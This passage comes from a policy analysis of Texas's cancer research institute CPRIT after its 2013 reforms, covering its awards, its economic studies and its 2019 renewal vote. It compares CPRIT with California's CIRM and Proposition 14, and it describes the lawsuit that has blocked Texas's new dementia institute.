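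Reviewers now had to send their ranked list, with reasons for each recommendation, directly to the oversight committee as well as to the program integration committee, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, written for a House committee. The chief executive, who replaced the executive director, had to sign an affidavit describing the peer review of every grant, according to BioCentury's *Texas revises CPRIT, moratorium continues* (2013). The new overseers also set out to ban the chief executive from discussing pending grants privately with committee members. The auditors had found that Gimson held such talks with some members before the full committee met.

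These rules would almost certainly have caught the Peloton grant, because someone would have had to swear to reviews that had never happened. The overseers would also have seen CTNeT's poor score, though they could still have approved its grant. The new rules' effect on the incubator is harder to judge, because CPRIT's own rules had let it skip scientific review. The new law required reviewers to score applications and explain their recommendations, but the result for a project that was part science and part business still depended heavily on which reviewers CPRIT chose.

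The law also left much power with the chief executive and the politicians. The chief executive and three officers whom the chief executive hires hold four of the five seats on the program integration committee, and the state health commissioner holds the fifth. Members of the oversight committee serve "at the pleasure" of the politician who appointed them, so a governor who disliked a vote could dismiss the three members that governors appoint. Publishing donations lets voters see some of these relationships but does not make the overseers independent.

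### How close CPRIT came to losing its money

Many legislators wanted to abolish CPRIT, according to Pete Geren, a former congressman who joined the new oversight committee. In December 2012, the House Appropriations Committee scheduled a meeting on whether to keep funding it. Because the constitution guaranteed CPRIT's existence but not its funding, a simple majority could have ended its grants by leaving them out of the next budget.

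CPRIT's $300 million a year was bond money that could not go to other programs, so The Cancer Letter (2012) was not quite right to warn that legislators could easily find another use for it. This restriction may have helped CPRIT, since no rival program would have gained the money if CPRIT lost it.

CPRIT also had powerful supporters. Perry kept defending its mission, and Nelson wanted to repair the institute. The legislature budgeted $595 million for it for 2014 and 2015, close to the maximum CPRIT could borrow in two years, according to the Texas Tribune's *CPRIT Operations Moratorium Lifted Following Reforms* (2013).

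The moratorium lasted more than ten months. State leaders made one large exception in March 2013, letting CPRIT proceed with 25 grants, worth $72 million, to recruit cancer researchers. The Texas Tribune's *State Leadership Allows CPRIT to Move Forward on Grants* (2013) reported that many of the recruits had already moved their families and laboratories to Texas.

Most scientists who already had a CPRIT contract kept working, but others had to wait. Gail Tomlinson, a children's cancer specialist in San Antonio, could not collect new data without the grant CPRIT had tentatively approved to expand her liver cancer research. Some cancer screening programs closed when their grants ran out. Kevin Gardner, a biologist at UT Southwestern whose grant was frozen, was glad that the state had cleaned up CPRIT but said the freeze had put "a serious dent" in research across Texas (Grens, in *Troubled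 Grant Giver Can Resume*).

Almost half of the delay came after the reform law took effect. The law had dissolved the old oversight committee, and CPRIT needed a new one before it could make grants. When Perry, Dewhurst and Straus lifted the moratorium on October 30, they had named eight of the nine members. The committee restarted grant-making at its first meeting on November 1, according to CPRIT (2014). By mid-November, staff had completed contracts for 26 of the 118 stalled grants.

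Texas fixed its institute much faster than California did. The new law took effect less than seven months after CPRIT disclosed the Peloton mistake. CPRIT's review rules were in ordinary statutes, which legislators could change by a simple majority without a new popular vote. CIRM's critics, who faced the 70 percent rule, never got the smaller board they wanted.

The same control put all of CPRIT's research at risk, including hundreds of grants that had gone through proper review. A research program with fewer supporters, or one whose scandal came during a budget crisis, might not have survived.

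CPRIT was also lucky with the timing. The Texas legislature meets in regular session for only about five months every two years, and the Peloton disclosure came six weeks before the 2013 session opened. If CPRIT had found the mistake in July 2013, the next regular session would not have opened until January 2015. The moratorium could have lasted well over a year unless the governor called a special session or state leaders decided to trust CPRIT without a new law.

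## Medical, scientific and economic results of Texas cancer funding

CPRIT has awarded about four fifths of its money since the 2013 reform. By May 2026 it had made 2,285 awards totaling $4.1 billion, according to its *Quarterly Snapshot* (2026). The money has helped bring 351 cancer researchers to Texas, paid for prevention work in every county and supported a start-up whose kidney cancer drug is now on the market. It is much less clear how much of this would have happened without CPRIT, and the economic studies it commissions estimate returns too large to believe.

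### Where the $4.1 billion went

CPRIT's 2025 annual report gives a slightly older total of $3.9 billion, awarded to 149 universities, companies and community organizations by August 31, 2025. The table breaks down the newer total. The dollar figures for companies and prevention come from CPRIT's fact sheet *Real Momentum Measurable Results* (2026), and the number of company awards from Strong and Park's *2025 Report from the Product Development Advisory Committee*, a presentation by CPRIT's business advisers. The academic figures are the totals minus the company and prevention figures.

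| Type of grant | Awards | Dollars | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic research and recruitment | About 1,850 | About $2.8 billion | 68% |
| Companies | 100 (to 2025) | $860 million | 21% |
| Prevention | 332 | $434 million | 11% |

Companies have recently received more than their long-run share of CPRIT's money. They got 28 percent in fiscal year 2024, according to CPRIT's *Fiscal Year 2024 Highlights* (2024). MD Anderson alone has received more than $725 million, about 18 percent of everything CPRIT has awarded. CPRIT funds a wider range of work than CIRM, which pays for laboratory research, clinical trials and training but has no comparable screening and vaccination program.

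The prevention projects had delivered 11.8 million services by May 2026. About 4.5 million were education and training, 3 million were "navigation" (help with getting care), and 4.4 million were clinical. These are totals of services rather than people, so a woman who attended a class, got help booking a mammogram and then had one could be counted three times. The clinical services also include vaccinations and help with quitting smoking, so the number of people screened is well below 4.4 million.

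CPRIT reports that its prevention projects detected 58,507 cancers and precursors (abnormal growths that can turn into cancer). Prevention spending was about $7,400 per detection, but that money also paid for vaccinations and classes. The projects probably saved far fewer than 58,507 lives, because many precursors never become cancer and other clinics would have found some of the tumors.

CPRIT also counts 72,559 patients in 452 "clinical trials or studies", about 17 times as many as CIRM. The comparison may overstate Texas's lead, because a study can enroll thousands of people without giving any of them a new treatment.

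### Peloton's kidney cancer drug

Peloton Therapeutics, the Dallas start-up whose $11 million award had skipped review in 2010, later developed belzutifan. The drug blocks HIF-2α, a protein that switches on genes. Pharmaceutical Technology describes the protein as linked to clear cell kidney cancer, the most common kind of kidney cancer.

Cells use the protein HIF-2α to cope with low oxygen, partly by turning on genes that make new blood vessels grow. When oxygen is plentiful, another protein, VHL, marks HIF-2α for destruction. Most clear cell kidney tumors have lost working VHL, so HIF-2α builds up and the tumor behaves as if it were short of oxygen, growing blood vessels that feed it. Belzutifan attaches to HIF-2α and keeps it from joining the partner protein it needs to switch on genes. William Kaelin, one of the reviewers who left CPRIT in protest in 2012, shared the 2019 Nobel Prize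 in medicine for work on this oxygen-sensing system.

Merck bought Peloton in May 2019, days before the start-up was due to go public. Merck agreed to pay $1.05 billion in cash, and up to $1.15 billion more if Peloton's drugs met regulatory and sales targets. The listing would have valued Peloton at $742 million, according to Renaissance Capital's *Merck acquires Peloton Therapeutics for $1.05 billion*.

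The FDA (2021) first approved belzutifan on August 13, 2021, for adults with von Hippel-Lindau disease, who inherit a faulty VHL gene and develop tumors in several organs. The approval covers kidney, brain, spinal cord and pancreatic tumors that need treatment but not immediate surgery. Urology Times' *FDA approves belzutifan for VHL-associated kidney cancer* (2021) reported that kidney tumors shrank substantially in 30 of the 61 patients (49 percent) in the trial supporting the approval. None of those tumors disappeared completely. In December 2023 the FDA extended the approval to a much larger group, people with advanced kidney cancer who had already tried two other types of drug.

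CPRIT deserves some credit for this, but probably not much. *Merck seeds Peloton breakaway with $2.2B acquisition offer* (Fitzhugh 2019) reports that Peloton had raised nearly $300 million by the time of the sale. CPRIT's $11 million, even if paid in full, equals about 4 percent of that amount. Early money can matter more than its size suggests, because a new company with no results has few other places to get it. But the research behind the drug came from UT Southwestern, and a promising drug from a leading medical center might well have found other backers.

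Belzutifan shows that Peloton was worth funding but does not settle whether CPRIT should have funded it without a review. Reviewers might easily have approved the application, in which case skipping the review saved a few months at most. The other two awards made without proper review, to the Houston incubator and the clinical trials network, both went badly.

A single success could not show whether review was worthwhile, even if the other two awards had gone well. If, hypothetically, 4 in 100 reviewed company grants led to an approved drug but only 2 in 100 unreviewed ones did, review would double the success rate. Yet an agency that abandoned review could still point to two successes in every hundred grants. Measuring the value of review would require comparing the companies that reviewers liked with the ones they turned down.

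CPRIT funded 100 of the 688 company applications it received from 2010 to 2025, and researchers could use its records to look up what became of the unsuccessful applicants. They would have to allow for a change in how CPRIT counts applications, because it now screens short preliminary applications before considering full ones. Strong and Park show companies winning 37 awards from 86 full applications in the last three of those years, compared with a 10 percent success rate before 2023. Measured against preliminary applications, and leaving out a special round for existing grantees, companies' chances were still about one in ten.

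### Money from companies

CPRIT reports that the companies it funded have raised a further $8.14 billion, about $9 for every dollar of grants. Investors and CPRIT's reviewers both look for promising companies, so they would often back the same ones even if the grants made no difference. CPRIT's total of 79 companies "started, expanded, or brought to Texas" is also cumulative. It would not fall when a company closed, so it doesn't show how many have failed.

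The state has received little from revenue sharing and royalties. CPRIT took in $1.17 million from these sources in the year to August 2025, and the account for this income held $8.4 million at the end of that year, according to a CPRIT quarterly financial report. That balance is about 1 percent of what CPRIT had awarded to companies and 0.8 percent of what Merck paid in cash for Peloton, though earlier income may already have left the account.

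A small return is normal for a grant program, since a grant doesn't make the state a shareholder. CPRIT's business advisers still want better terms. Strong and Park wrote that CPRIT "should not be last in line to get a payout". They also recommended repeating the special round for existing grantees every year. That recommendation warrants more skepticism because the committee included Sarah Hein, whose company March Biosciences won a CPRIT grant in 2024.

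In 2025 Senator Bryan Hughes proposed in *S.B. No. 2796* that CPRIT have a chief investment officer and give priority to projects likely to reach the market within 15 years and repay the state in full within 20. By comparison, belzutifan reached the market 11 years after CPRIT's award. Basic research rarely produces revenue for its funder, so a strict repayment test would push CPRIT toward the commercial work that its scientists thought it favored too much in 2012.

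### Recruitment and James Allison's Nobel Prize

A recruitment grant goes to a Texas institution to help it hire a particular scientist and set up a laboratory. In 2022, for example, CPRIT awarded Texas A&M about $6 million to recruit Vanderlei Bagnato, a physicist from Brazil who treats skin cancer with light-based therapies.

The most famous recruit is James Allison, who moved to MD Anderson with the help of a $10 million CPRIT grant in 2011. He shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in medicine with Tasuku Honjo for discoveries that led to new cancer drugs. The Perryman Group's *An Economic Assessment of the Cost of Cancer in Texas* (2024), CPRIT's second most recent economic study, mentions the prize three times.

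Allison did the prizewinning work long before the grant, and CPRIT deserves no credit for it or for the first drug based on it. In the 1990s, his laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, blocked CTLA-4, a molecule that restrains the immune system's T cells, and found that mice could then reject tumors. The FDA approved the drug, ipilimumab, in March 2011.

The grant helped bring Allison to Houston, where he kept working on why these drugs help some patients and fail others. His presence probably made it easier to hire other immunologists. How much the grant mattered depends on whether MD Anderson, one of the richest cancer centers in the country, could have found the $10 million elsewhere. Patients outside Texas gained even less from the move, since Allison already ran a large laboratory at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and would presumably have continued his work there.

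The same problem affects the $4.31 billion that CPRIT's academic grantees have raised from other sources. When a senior scientist moves from Boston to Dallas, federal grants often move too, which brings new money to Texas but not to cancer research as a whole. CPRIT also points out that Texas now has three cancer centers designated "comprehensive" by the National Cancer Institute, up from one, MD Anderson. Hundreds of recruits plausibly helped the other two qualify, but universities that were building up cancer research would have hired some of them anyway.

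A fairer test would compare the scientists who accepted these offers with those who won CPRIT's approval but stayed where they were. If the recruits later published more or won more federal grants than the others, CPRIT's grants would have done more than relocate good researchers. Neither CPRIT's fact sheet nor the economic study includes this comparison.

### The Perryman economic studies

The Perryman Group, a consulting firm in Waco, first estimates CPRIT's effect on the Texas economy with an input-output model, the usual method for job estimates like CIRM's. It then adds "secondary" benefits, such as better health, spin-off companies and the value of new treatments.

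| Effect in 2024 | Output | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on operations, prevention and research | $0.67 billion | 7,638 |
| Better health from screening and prevention | $0.40 billion | 3,290 |
| Secondary effects of research | $26.1 billion | 213,650 |
| Total | $27.1 billion | 224,575 |

The last kind of effect accounts for 96 percent of the output and is the least certain. According to its appendices, The Perryman Group estimated it from typical rates of return in other studies of medical research and from the recruits and matching funds that CPRIT reported, not by tracing CPRIT's discoveries to patients. The firm cautions that its returns for screening are "unlikely to be specific to Texas" and that those for research are based partly on experience elsewhere.

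These borrowed rates give implausible results when applied to CPRIT. By the study's own figures for the size of the state economy, a program that awards less than $300 million a year would account for about 1 percent of Texas's output and 1.5 percent of its jobs. The study also estimates that Texas would gain almost $27.1 billion a year by 2054 if its cancer rates fell to the average of the five states with the lowest rates. By the borrowed rates, CPRIT would already be worth as much to the economy as that fall in cancer.

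The study's best-known figure is that each dollar invested through CPRIT returned $98.53 in output in 2024. The firm appears to have divided $27.1 billion by about $275.5 million, roughly one year of grants. But the $27.1 billion includes the effects of nearly 15 years of grants, totaling $3.65 billion. Dividing by that total gives about $7.40. This isn't a proper rate of return either, because it compares one year's benefits with many years' costs, but it shows how much the result depends on how many years of grants are counted.

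The ratio rose from $16.44 in the Perryman Group's 2015 study to $66.87 in the 2021 study and $99.56 in the 2023 study. It rose partly because benefits accumulate as old grants continue to count, while yearly spending stays about the same. The firm also adopted higher rates of return over that period, and says that recent results are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

In the study, the firm tries to allow for other uses of the money. It credits CPRIT with $22.6 billion in state taxes since the institute began, or $22.1 billion after subtracting what typical state spending would have brought in. The firm therefore assumes that typical spending would have produced only about 2 percent as much tax revenue, and that assumption needs evidence.

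The study's comparison with other states is not much better. Bioscience manufacturing jobs grew by 37.5 percent in Texas from 2010, compared with 16.4 percent nationally and 10.9 percent in California. The study calls CPRIT a major reason for the difference. But overall employment also grew faster in Texas than nationally, and California's slower growth came while CIRM was spending billions of dollars there.

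Nobody seems to have checked the numbers very closely. The study's main table puts the personal income that CPRIT generated at $116 billion, more than four times the output that supposedly produced it. Ratios elsewhere in the study imply $16 billion, so this is probably a typing error. CPRIT's 2026 fact sheet lists $1.38 billion in total spending from its activities in 2025 but $2.57 billion in state and local taxes, which can't exceed the spending they come from. CPRIT evidently took the spending figure from the direct effects and the tax figure from the total including secondary benefits.

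The direct estimates are more believable. For each dollar of grants, they amount to roughly $2.40 of output, helped by matching funds, and about 12 cents of state tax revenue. On that basis CPRIT does not pay for itself, and Texans would have to justify it by what it does for cancer patients.

### Audits and the missing comparison groups

Outside auditors examine CPRIT's accounts every year. Crowe's *Independent Auditor's Report* covers the financial statements for the year to August 2025, and CPRIT lists separate internal audits of how it monitors grants. These checks matter because CPRIT once could not produce invoices for most of the payments that auditors tested, but they can't show whether the research was any good.

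CPRIT also had one of its own grantees assess its prevention awards from 2010 to 2020, according to the agency's *Fiscal Year 2026 Program Priorities*. The grantee may know the program well, but it also depends on CPRIT for funding, so its assessment carries less weight than an outsider's.

CPRIT's published totals for recruits, patients, detected cancers and follow-on funding have no comparison group, so they can't show what the grants caused. For prevention, researchers would have trouble finding one now, because the projects have reached all 254 counties, but they could still compare counties that got projects earlier with those that got them later. If doctors began finding cancers at an earlier stage in each county soon after its screening project opened, but not in similar counties still waiting for one, that would be good evidence that the screening worked.

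## Renewal votes in Texas in 2019 and California in 2020

CPRIT and CIRM each began with permission to borrow $3 billion, and each went back to voters for more before anyone had properly measured what the first money had achieved. Texas legislators arranged the second vote while CPRIT could still make awards. CIRM had stopped taking applications for new projects 16 months before California's vote in November 2020. It had almost no money left to spend, although its place in the state constitution was still secure.

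### Texas renews early

By February 2019 CPRIT had awarded $2.26 billion. Supporters of a second bond warned that CPRIT might make its last awards in the 2020–21 budget period, according to the Texas House Research Organization's *Increasing CPRIT's bond authority from $3 billion to $6 billion* (2019). State law would also end CPRIT's power to make grants on August 31, 2022, but legislators could extend that date on their own.

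Proposition 6 raised the constitutional limit on CPRIT's bonds from $3 billion to $6 billion and kept the limit of $300 million a year. It passed the House by 130 votes to 15 and the Senate unanimously, according to Ballotpedia's *Texas Proposition 6, Cancer Prevention and Research Institute Bonds Amendment (2019)*. In 2007, 26 representatives and seven senators had voted against creating CPRIT, so the institute had gained support in the legislature despite the scandal of 2012. Nobody testified against the amendment in the House committee. Drug companies, chambers of commerce and Rice University, which had applied for the failed incubator, registered in favor.

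The few opponents came from both left and right. Texas Action, a conservative group, said that CPRIT had been designed as a temporary program and should close on schedule. Progress Texas, a liberal group, also opposed the measure. According to the House Research Organization's summary, opponents argued that cancer research was not an essential function of state government and that legislators should use CPRIT's remaining years to plan how it could support itself. The request for a plan was reasonable, since a second bond would leave CPRIT just as dependent on borrowing. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram endorsed the amendment but wanted legislators to find long-term funding without further debt.

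Texas voters approved the amendment on November 5, 2019, with 64.02 percent in favor. The American Cancer Society's advocacy arm led the campaign and provided $176,827 of the $277,685 that supporters raised. No committee registered to oppose it.

CPRIT did not have to stop making awards for lack of bonds, and its one long break in grant-making, the 2012–13 moratorium, had a different cause. Between February 2019 and May 2026 its total awards rose by about $250 million a year, to $4.1 billion. At that pace the second $3 billion will run out in the early 2030s, and legislators will have to decide whether to ask voters again.

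### CIRM runs out of money

CIRM's first $3 billion lasted longer than the planned ten years, but CIRM stopped accepting applications for new projects on July 1, 2019. It still had $132 million that October, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 14, Stem Cell Research Institute Bond Initiative (2020)*. According to The Scientist's *Stem Cell Funding Agency CIRM Is Nearly Out of Funds*, CIRM had $88 million in requests pending but only $33 million left to award, so most of the $132 million was presumably set aside for existing projects and running costs.

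CIRM tried and failed to raise $200 million from private sources to cover the gap, according to the bioethics news site BioEdge, citing the journal Science. In 2006, philanthropists had lent CIRM $45 million because it could repay them from bonds that voters had already approved. In 2019, CIRM had committed nearly all its bond money, so repayment of any new loan would have depended on an election more than a year away.

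By June 2020 CIRM had about $30 million left for grants and employed 35 full-time staff, down from more than 50, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 14* (2020). It was still making some awards, including a $5 million round for COVID-19 research that spring. If voters rejected the new bond, CIRM planned to begin closing that winter, keeping a few staff to oversee unfinished projects.

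### Klein goes back to the voters

Klein, who had written Proposition 71, filed a second initiative, 17,000 words long, on October 10, 2019. California Stem Cell Report (2019) noted that only Klein, as its sponsor, could change the draft, and that the deadline for changes was that November. Since 2014, California law has required legislators to hold public hearings on an initiative once its backers collect a quarter of the signatures they need. Klein's campaign announced that it had reached that point in February 2020, too late for a hearing to alter the text.

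The campaign suspended signature gathering in March because of the pandemic but submitted 924,216 signatures in May, above the 623,212 required. Klein paid the $4.1 million cost of collecting them. In total, he contributed $8.1 million of the $19.7 million that supporters raised.

Opponents raised $1,350. Shortly before the election, supporters had reported spending over $18 million, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *CIRM May Be on the Verge of Winning*. Ballotpedia puts their final spending at $24.3 million.

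Newspapers provided most of the opposition. Ballotpedia lists eight editorial boards against Proposition 14 and one, The Sacramento Bee's, in favor. Several argued that the federal limits that had prompted the first measure were gone and that California should not take on more debt during a pandemic. The Los Angeles Times suggested paying for CIRM's basic operations from the General Fund for a couple of years while the state looked for a cheaper plan. Jeff Sheehy, a member of CIRM's board, also opposed the measure, according to CalMatters' *Proposition 14*. Its supporters included Governor Gavin Newsom, the rest of CIRM's leadership and the regents of the University of California, which was the largest recipient of CIRM's grants.

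The campaign again made large claims. Supporters wrote in the official voter guide that nearly half of California families included someone who could benefit. They also credited the state's funding with 92 clinical trials, but CIRM's own count was 64.

Proposition 14 passed with 51.09 percent of the 16.8 million votes cast on it. It would have failed if about 183,000 yes voters had voted no.

### What Proposition 14 changed

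The terms of the new measure come from CIRM's copy of the full text, *The California Stem Cell Research, Treatments, and Cures Initiative of 2020* (2020).

| | Proposition 71 (2004) | Proposition 14 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $3 billion | $5.5 billion, at least $1.5 billion of it for diseases of the brain and nervous system |
| Yearly limit on bond sales, with carry-over | $350 million | $540 million |
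| Limit on administration | 6 percent of proceeds | 7.5 percent of proceeds |
| Limit on staff | 50 (removed in 2010) | 70, plus 15 for patient access |
| Board members | 29 | 35 |
| Use of the state's share of royalties | Any state program | Treatment for patients who cannot afford it |

The limit on administration is looser than the old one, although the text presents it as strict accountability. It allows 3.5 percent for general administration, 3 percent for running grant programs and 1 percent for staff who work on patient access, a total of $412.5 million. In a budget presentation, CIRM lists another $100 million for "grant compliance", which would bring the total to about 9.3 percent of the bonds. That money appears to come from a clause that lets CIRM use up to 2 percent of its grant funds for other purposes. CIRM had 68 staff in June 2026, so the limit on employees was not yet restricting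 it much.

Klein also widened the range of research that CIRM could fund, adding mental health, the delivery of therapies to patients and "aging as a pathology". The measure let a majority of the board approve promising work that did not involve stem cells. Zach Hall, CIRM's first president, told Nature that California might do better with an institute for CRISPR, a method of editing genes, according to California Stem Cell Report's *No. 1 Read* (2020). Klein replied that he had kept the mandate broad so that CIRM could follow the science. The broader mandate made CIRM less dependent on one technology but weakened the case for a separate stem cell agency.

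The most substantial new provisions concerned access to trials and treatments. A 17-member working group, including experts on insurance and hospital billing, advises the board on helping Californians join trials and afford the resulting treatments. CIRM must expand its network of trial clinics and add community centers in other parts of the state. The first three centers, in Fresno, Loma Linda and Torrance, started work in March and April 2026. CIRM can also cover travel, meals and lodging for trial participants and their caregivers.

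Royalties will not pay for many treatments soon. By 2020 the state had received about $350,000 from inventions CIRM had funded, probably less than the price of treating one child with Kresladi.

### Which criticisms the new text answered

Legislators had tried in 2008 to put access for low-income patients into law, and Proposition 14 went further than their bill. The proposition also made the board slightly more accountable. The board must hold at least four public meetings a year instead of two, and it can recommend, by a 60 percent vote, that officials remove a member they appointed. Officials also got one chance to replace members who had served at least half their terms. Legislators could amend the new provisions without the waiting period in Proposition 71.

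Legislative amendments still needed 70 percent of each house and the governor's signature. Proposition 14 also left out most of the advice from earlier reviews of CIRM's governance. The Little Hoover Commission had recommended 15 board members with four-year terms, but the measure kept terms of six and eight years and added six seats: two for University of California campuses, two for mental health advocates and two for nurses. CIRM's performance audits still did not have to assess its science.

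The new conflict rules are weaker than CIRM's *Summary of the Major Components* suggests. The summary states that the board must develop conflict standards in consultation with the National Academy of Sciences, but the measure's text leaves both the consultation and the degree of alignment with the academy's standards to the board's discretion. Under the measure, votes on strategic plans, research budgets and plans for new grant rounds do not count as conflicts, so a university executive can help create a program for which the university will apply. In 2020, California Stem Cell Report calculated that 79 percent of CIRM's award money, or $2.1 billion, had gone to institutions with links to board members.

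Since 2013, board members from universities and research institutes had not voted on grant applications. This restriction remained board policy rather than law after Proposition 14, which bars members only from decisions on awards to their own employers.

As CIRM's chair, Klein had opposed a smaller board and shorter terms, so it is not surprising that he left them out of the measure. If the legislature had written it, critics could have demanded governance changes in return for their help in reaching the required two-thirds vote. Klein avoided that bargaining by collecting signatures to put the measure on the ballot, where voters could only accept or reject it as a whole.

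### Why support rose in Texas and fell in California

| | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the first vote | 61% (2007) | 59% (2004) |
| Support in the renewal vote | 64% (2019) | 51% (2020) |
| New borrowing | $3 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Raised by supporters for the renewal | $0.28 million | $19.7 million |
| Raised by opponents of the renewal | None | $1,350 |
| Editorial boards for and against | 9 to 0 | 1 to 8 |

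Both institutes had produced results, but neither could yet point to a well-known cure. Belzutifan, the kidney cancer drug that CPRIT had helped to fund, was not approved until 2021. Texas newspapers mostly praised the researchers and companies that CPRIT had attracted, and The Dallas Morning News also cited James Allison's Nobel Prize. The Corpus Christi Caller-Times dismissed the mismanagement as "old history". CIRM could also list trials and discoveries, but the 2004 campaign had led Californians to expect cures. A research program that promises less at the start is probably easier to renew.

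President Barack Obama had also lifted most of Bush's federal limits on stem cell research in 2009. Opponents wrote in the voter guide that the National Institutes of Health was spending $1.5 billion a year on the same type of research. In the measure's text, Klein cited new federal restrictions and threatened cuts, but this argument was vaguer than his 2004 one. The argument for CPRIT had never depended on a federal ban.

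Campaign spending does not explain the difference between the states. Texas supporters spent about 22 cents for each yes vote, compared with $2.83 in California. Klein's side raised about a fifth less in 2020 than in 2004, but opponents also had even less money than before, so a better-funded opposition can't explain the fall in support. Because the result was so narrow, though, supporters' spending in 2020 may well have saved CIRM.

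Differences in timing and in voters' past support for ballot measures also make the comparison difficult. Texans voted before the pandemic, in a low-turnout election. Californians voted in a presidential election during a recession, and CIRM might have done better in a normal year. Texas voters had approved 91 percent of proposed constitutional amendments from 1995 to 2018, while California voters had approved 73 percent of bond measures since 1993.

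### How long CIRM's money will last

Proposition 14 provides no money beyond the $5.5 billion. In June 2026 CIRM had about $3.05 billion left for awards, not counting its access and affordability funds. *Revised Research Budget Forecast* (Canet-Avilés, 2026) proposed spreading this money over seven budget years, ending in June 2033. CIRM's earlier forecast had ended in June 2031.

| Budget year | Planned awards, $ million |
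|---|---|
| 2026–27 | 662 |
| 2027–28 | 571 |
| 2028–29 | 592 |
| 2029–30 | 370 |
| 2030–31 | 444 |
| 2031–32 | 270 |
| 2032–33 | 139 |

About 60 percent of the money would go out in the first three years. Early laboratory research would get only $25 million in 2031–32 and nothing the year after, so some scientists would run short of funding well before 2033. Most of the money has yet to be borrowed, and any long interruption in bond sales would disrupt the schedule.

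CIRM could also run out of money sooner. In April 2026 it had not ruled out a proposal to spend nearly $1 billion a year, and Klein wanted it to double its spending, according to *California Research Agency Not Ruling Out Spending Nearly $1 Billion Annually* (Jensen, 2026). At nearly $1 billion a year, the $3.05 billion would last only until about the middle of 2029. Faster spending could bring promising treatments to patients earlier and might give CIRM more successes to show voters, but it would leave less time for trials to finish before the next election.

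Under the slower plan, a vote in November 2032 would come just before the last awards, and a vote in November 2030 would give CIRM some protection against another gap. CIRM has already begun a multi-year publicity campaign, which Jensen suggested could be important when the money runs out. It will no longer be the only state-funded medical research program with a claim on voters' support. LAist's *The research center that stands to gain $4 billion* (2026) reports that voters approved $4 billion for an immunology institute in November 2026.

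## The Texas dementia institute, approved in 2025 and still unable to spend

In November 2025, Texas voters approved a second research institute modeled on CPRIT, for diseases of the aging brain. The Dementia Prevention and Research Institute of Texas (DPRIT) was due to receive $3 billion in cash on January 1, 2026. Nine days after the election, three voters without a lawyer sued to overturn the result, and the institute has been unable to spend anything since. Langford (2026) reported in *Texas’ $3B dementia fund languishes in court a year later* that, as of November 2026, the institute's future depended on an appeals court and a newly elected legislature.

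### A copy of CPRIT, paid for in cash

DPRIT covers Alzheimer's disease, other dementias, Parkinson's disease and related disorders. It can pay for laboratory research, drug development, clinical trials, buildings and prevention programs. About 459,000 Texans have an Alzheimer's diagnosis, roughly 12 percent of residents over 65, according to state health department figures cited by the Texas Tribune.

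The new constitutional section, reprinted in Texas Legal Guide's *Article III, Section 68 of the Texas Constitution* (2025), closely follows CPRIT's. Under it, the legislature "shall establish" the institute but sets most of its rules by ordinary statute. If DPRIT's grant review failed as CPRIT's did in 2012, legislators could change the review process by a simple majority.

The two institutes differ most in where their money comes from:

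| | CPRIT | DPRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Up to $6 billion | $3 billion |
| Source | Bonds, repaid with interest from general revenue | Cash from the General Revenue Fund |
| Yearly limit | $300 million in new bonds | $300 million in new appropriations |
| Appropriation by the legislature | Required | Required |
| Recipient's own money | Half of the grant | Half of the grant |
| What the state would save by ending it | Future debt service | Whatever remains of the $3 billion |

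Paying in cash avoids several problems that can delay a bond program. DPRIT doesn't need investors or a favorable bond market, its money doesn't count toward the state's debt limit, and taxpayers owe no interest. But a state can do this only when it has billions of dollars to spare, as Texas did in 2025. The amendment also exempts the transfer from the constitutional limit on the growth of state spending, so legislators did not have to restrain other spending to make room for it.

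The $3 billion goes into a special fund outside general revenue, but DPRIT can spend only what the legislature appropriates. The legislature "may appropriate not more than $300 million" from the fund for each fiscal year, plus any unspent money carried over from the year before. There is no minimum, so legislators could give DPRIT nothing under this rule. CIRM can spend its bond money without a legislative vote.

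If DPRIT spent the full $300 million a year, the fund would last ten years. It would not grow in the meantime, because the amendment sends the interest to general revenue and the fund pays its own management costs. With inflation at 3 percent, the last $300 million would buy about as much research as $230 million would in the first year. The state also has a small incentive to spend slowly, because general revenue would gain $120 million from a year in which the fund earned 4 percent and DPRIT spent nothing.

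Legislators may also be more tempted to end a program that holds a large cash balance than one that only has permission to borrow. When they decided CPRIT's future in 2013, closing it would not have given its bond money to any other program. Closing DPRIT would free up to $3 billion at once. To redirect that money, though, legislators would have to amend the Texas Constitution again rather than just pass a budget, because the constitution forbids them to divert a special fund from its purpose.

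### How a lawsuit blocked the amendment

DPRIT appeared on the ballot as Proposition 14, the same number as California's 2020 measure, and was one of 17 constitutional amendments that Texans approved on November 4, 2025. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, a Republican, had made the institute a priority. In *Lt. Gov. Dan Patrick Statement on DPRIT Lawsuit* (2025), he put the yes vote at 68.5 percent, more than CPRIT received in either of its elections. About 2 million people voted for it.

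Shannon Huggins, Lars Kuslich and Jose Silvester filed an election contest in Travis County on November 13. They argued that 251 of the state's 254 counties had used voting machines that nobody had properly tested, and asked for a new election. Huggins and Kuslich had filed earlier challenges about voting machines in other elections.

The claim was weak. The Texas secretary of state tests and approves the machines, and federal certification, which the plaintiffs said was missing, is voluntary. David Becker, a former voting rights lawyer at the US Department of Justice, told the Texas Tribune that anyone who doubted the machines could ask for a count of the paper ballots. The plaintiffs did not ask for one, though with a margin of more than two to one, a small sample would have been enough to confirm the result.

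They also challenged only one of the 17 amendments, although the same machines had counted the votes on all of them. Huggins said she had nothing against dementia research and that the group had picked Proposition 14 because of how much taxpayer money it involved. According to the Tribune, legal experts and lawmakers believe plaintiffs in such cases mainly want to stop expensive measures.

The suit blocked DPRIT even though no judge had found any merit in it. Under the law then in force, a constitutional amendment could not take effect while someone was contesting its election result in court. The plaintiffs therefore did not need an injunction, which is normally required to stop a law before trial. Governor Greg Abbott declared the result final on November 19 but noted that his certification would have no effect until the case ended.

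Opponents of state spending had tried this in 2023, when they filed several suits over voting machines to block that year's amendments, which included billions of dollars of spending. The state got around those suits by showing that the plaintiffs had not properly served the secretary of state (formally delivered the lawsuit to her), which allowed Abbott to certify the results. In 2025 the plaintiffs did serve the secretary of state. They failed to serve Abbott and the comptroller, but that mistake did not unblock the amendment.

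A 2021 amendment to let counties issue more bonds for roads has fared worse. Although 63 percent of voters approved it, opponents argued that its ballot wording was too vague and won in a district court. By December 2025 it had not taken effect, and the state had not said whether it would appeal.

### House Bill 16

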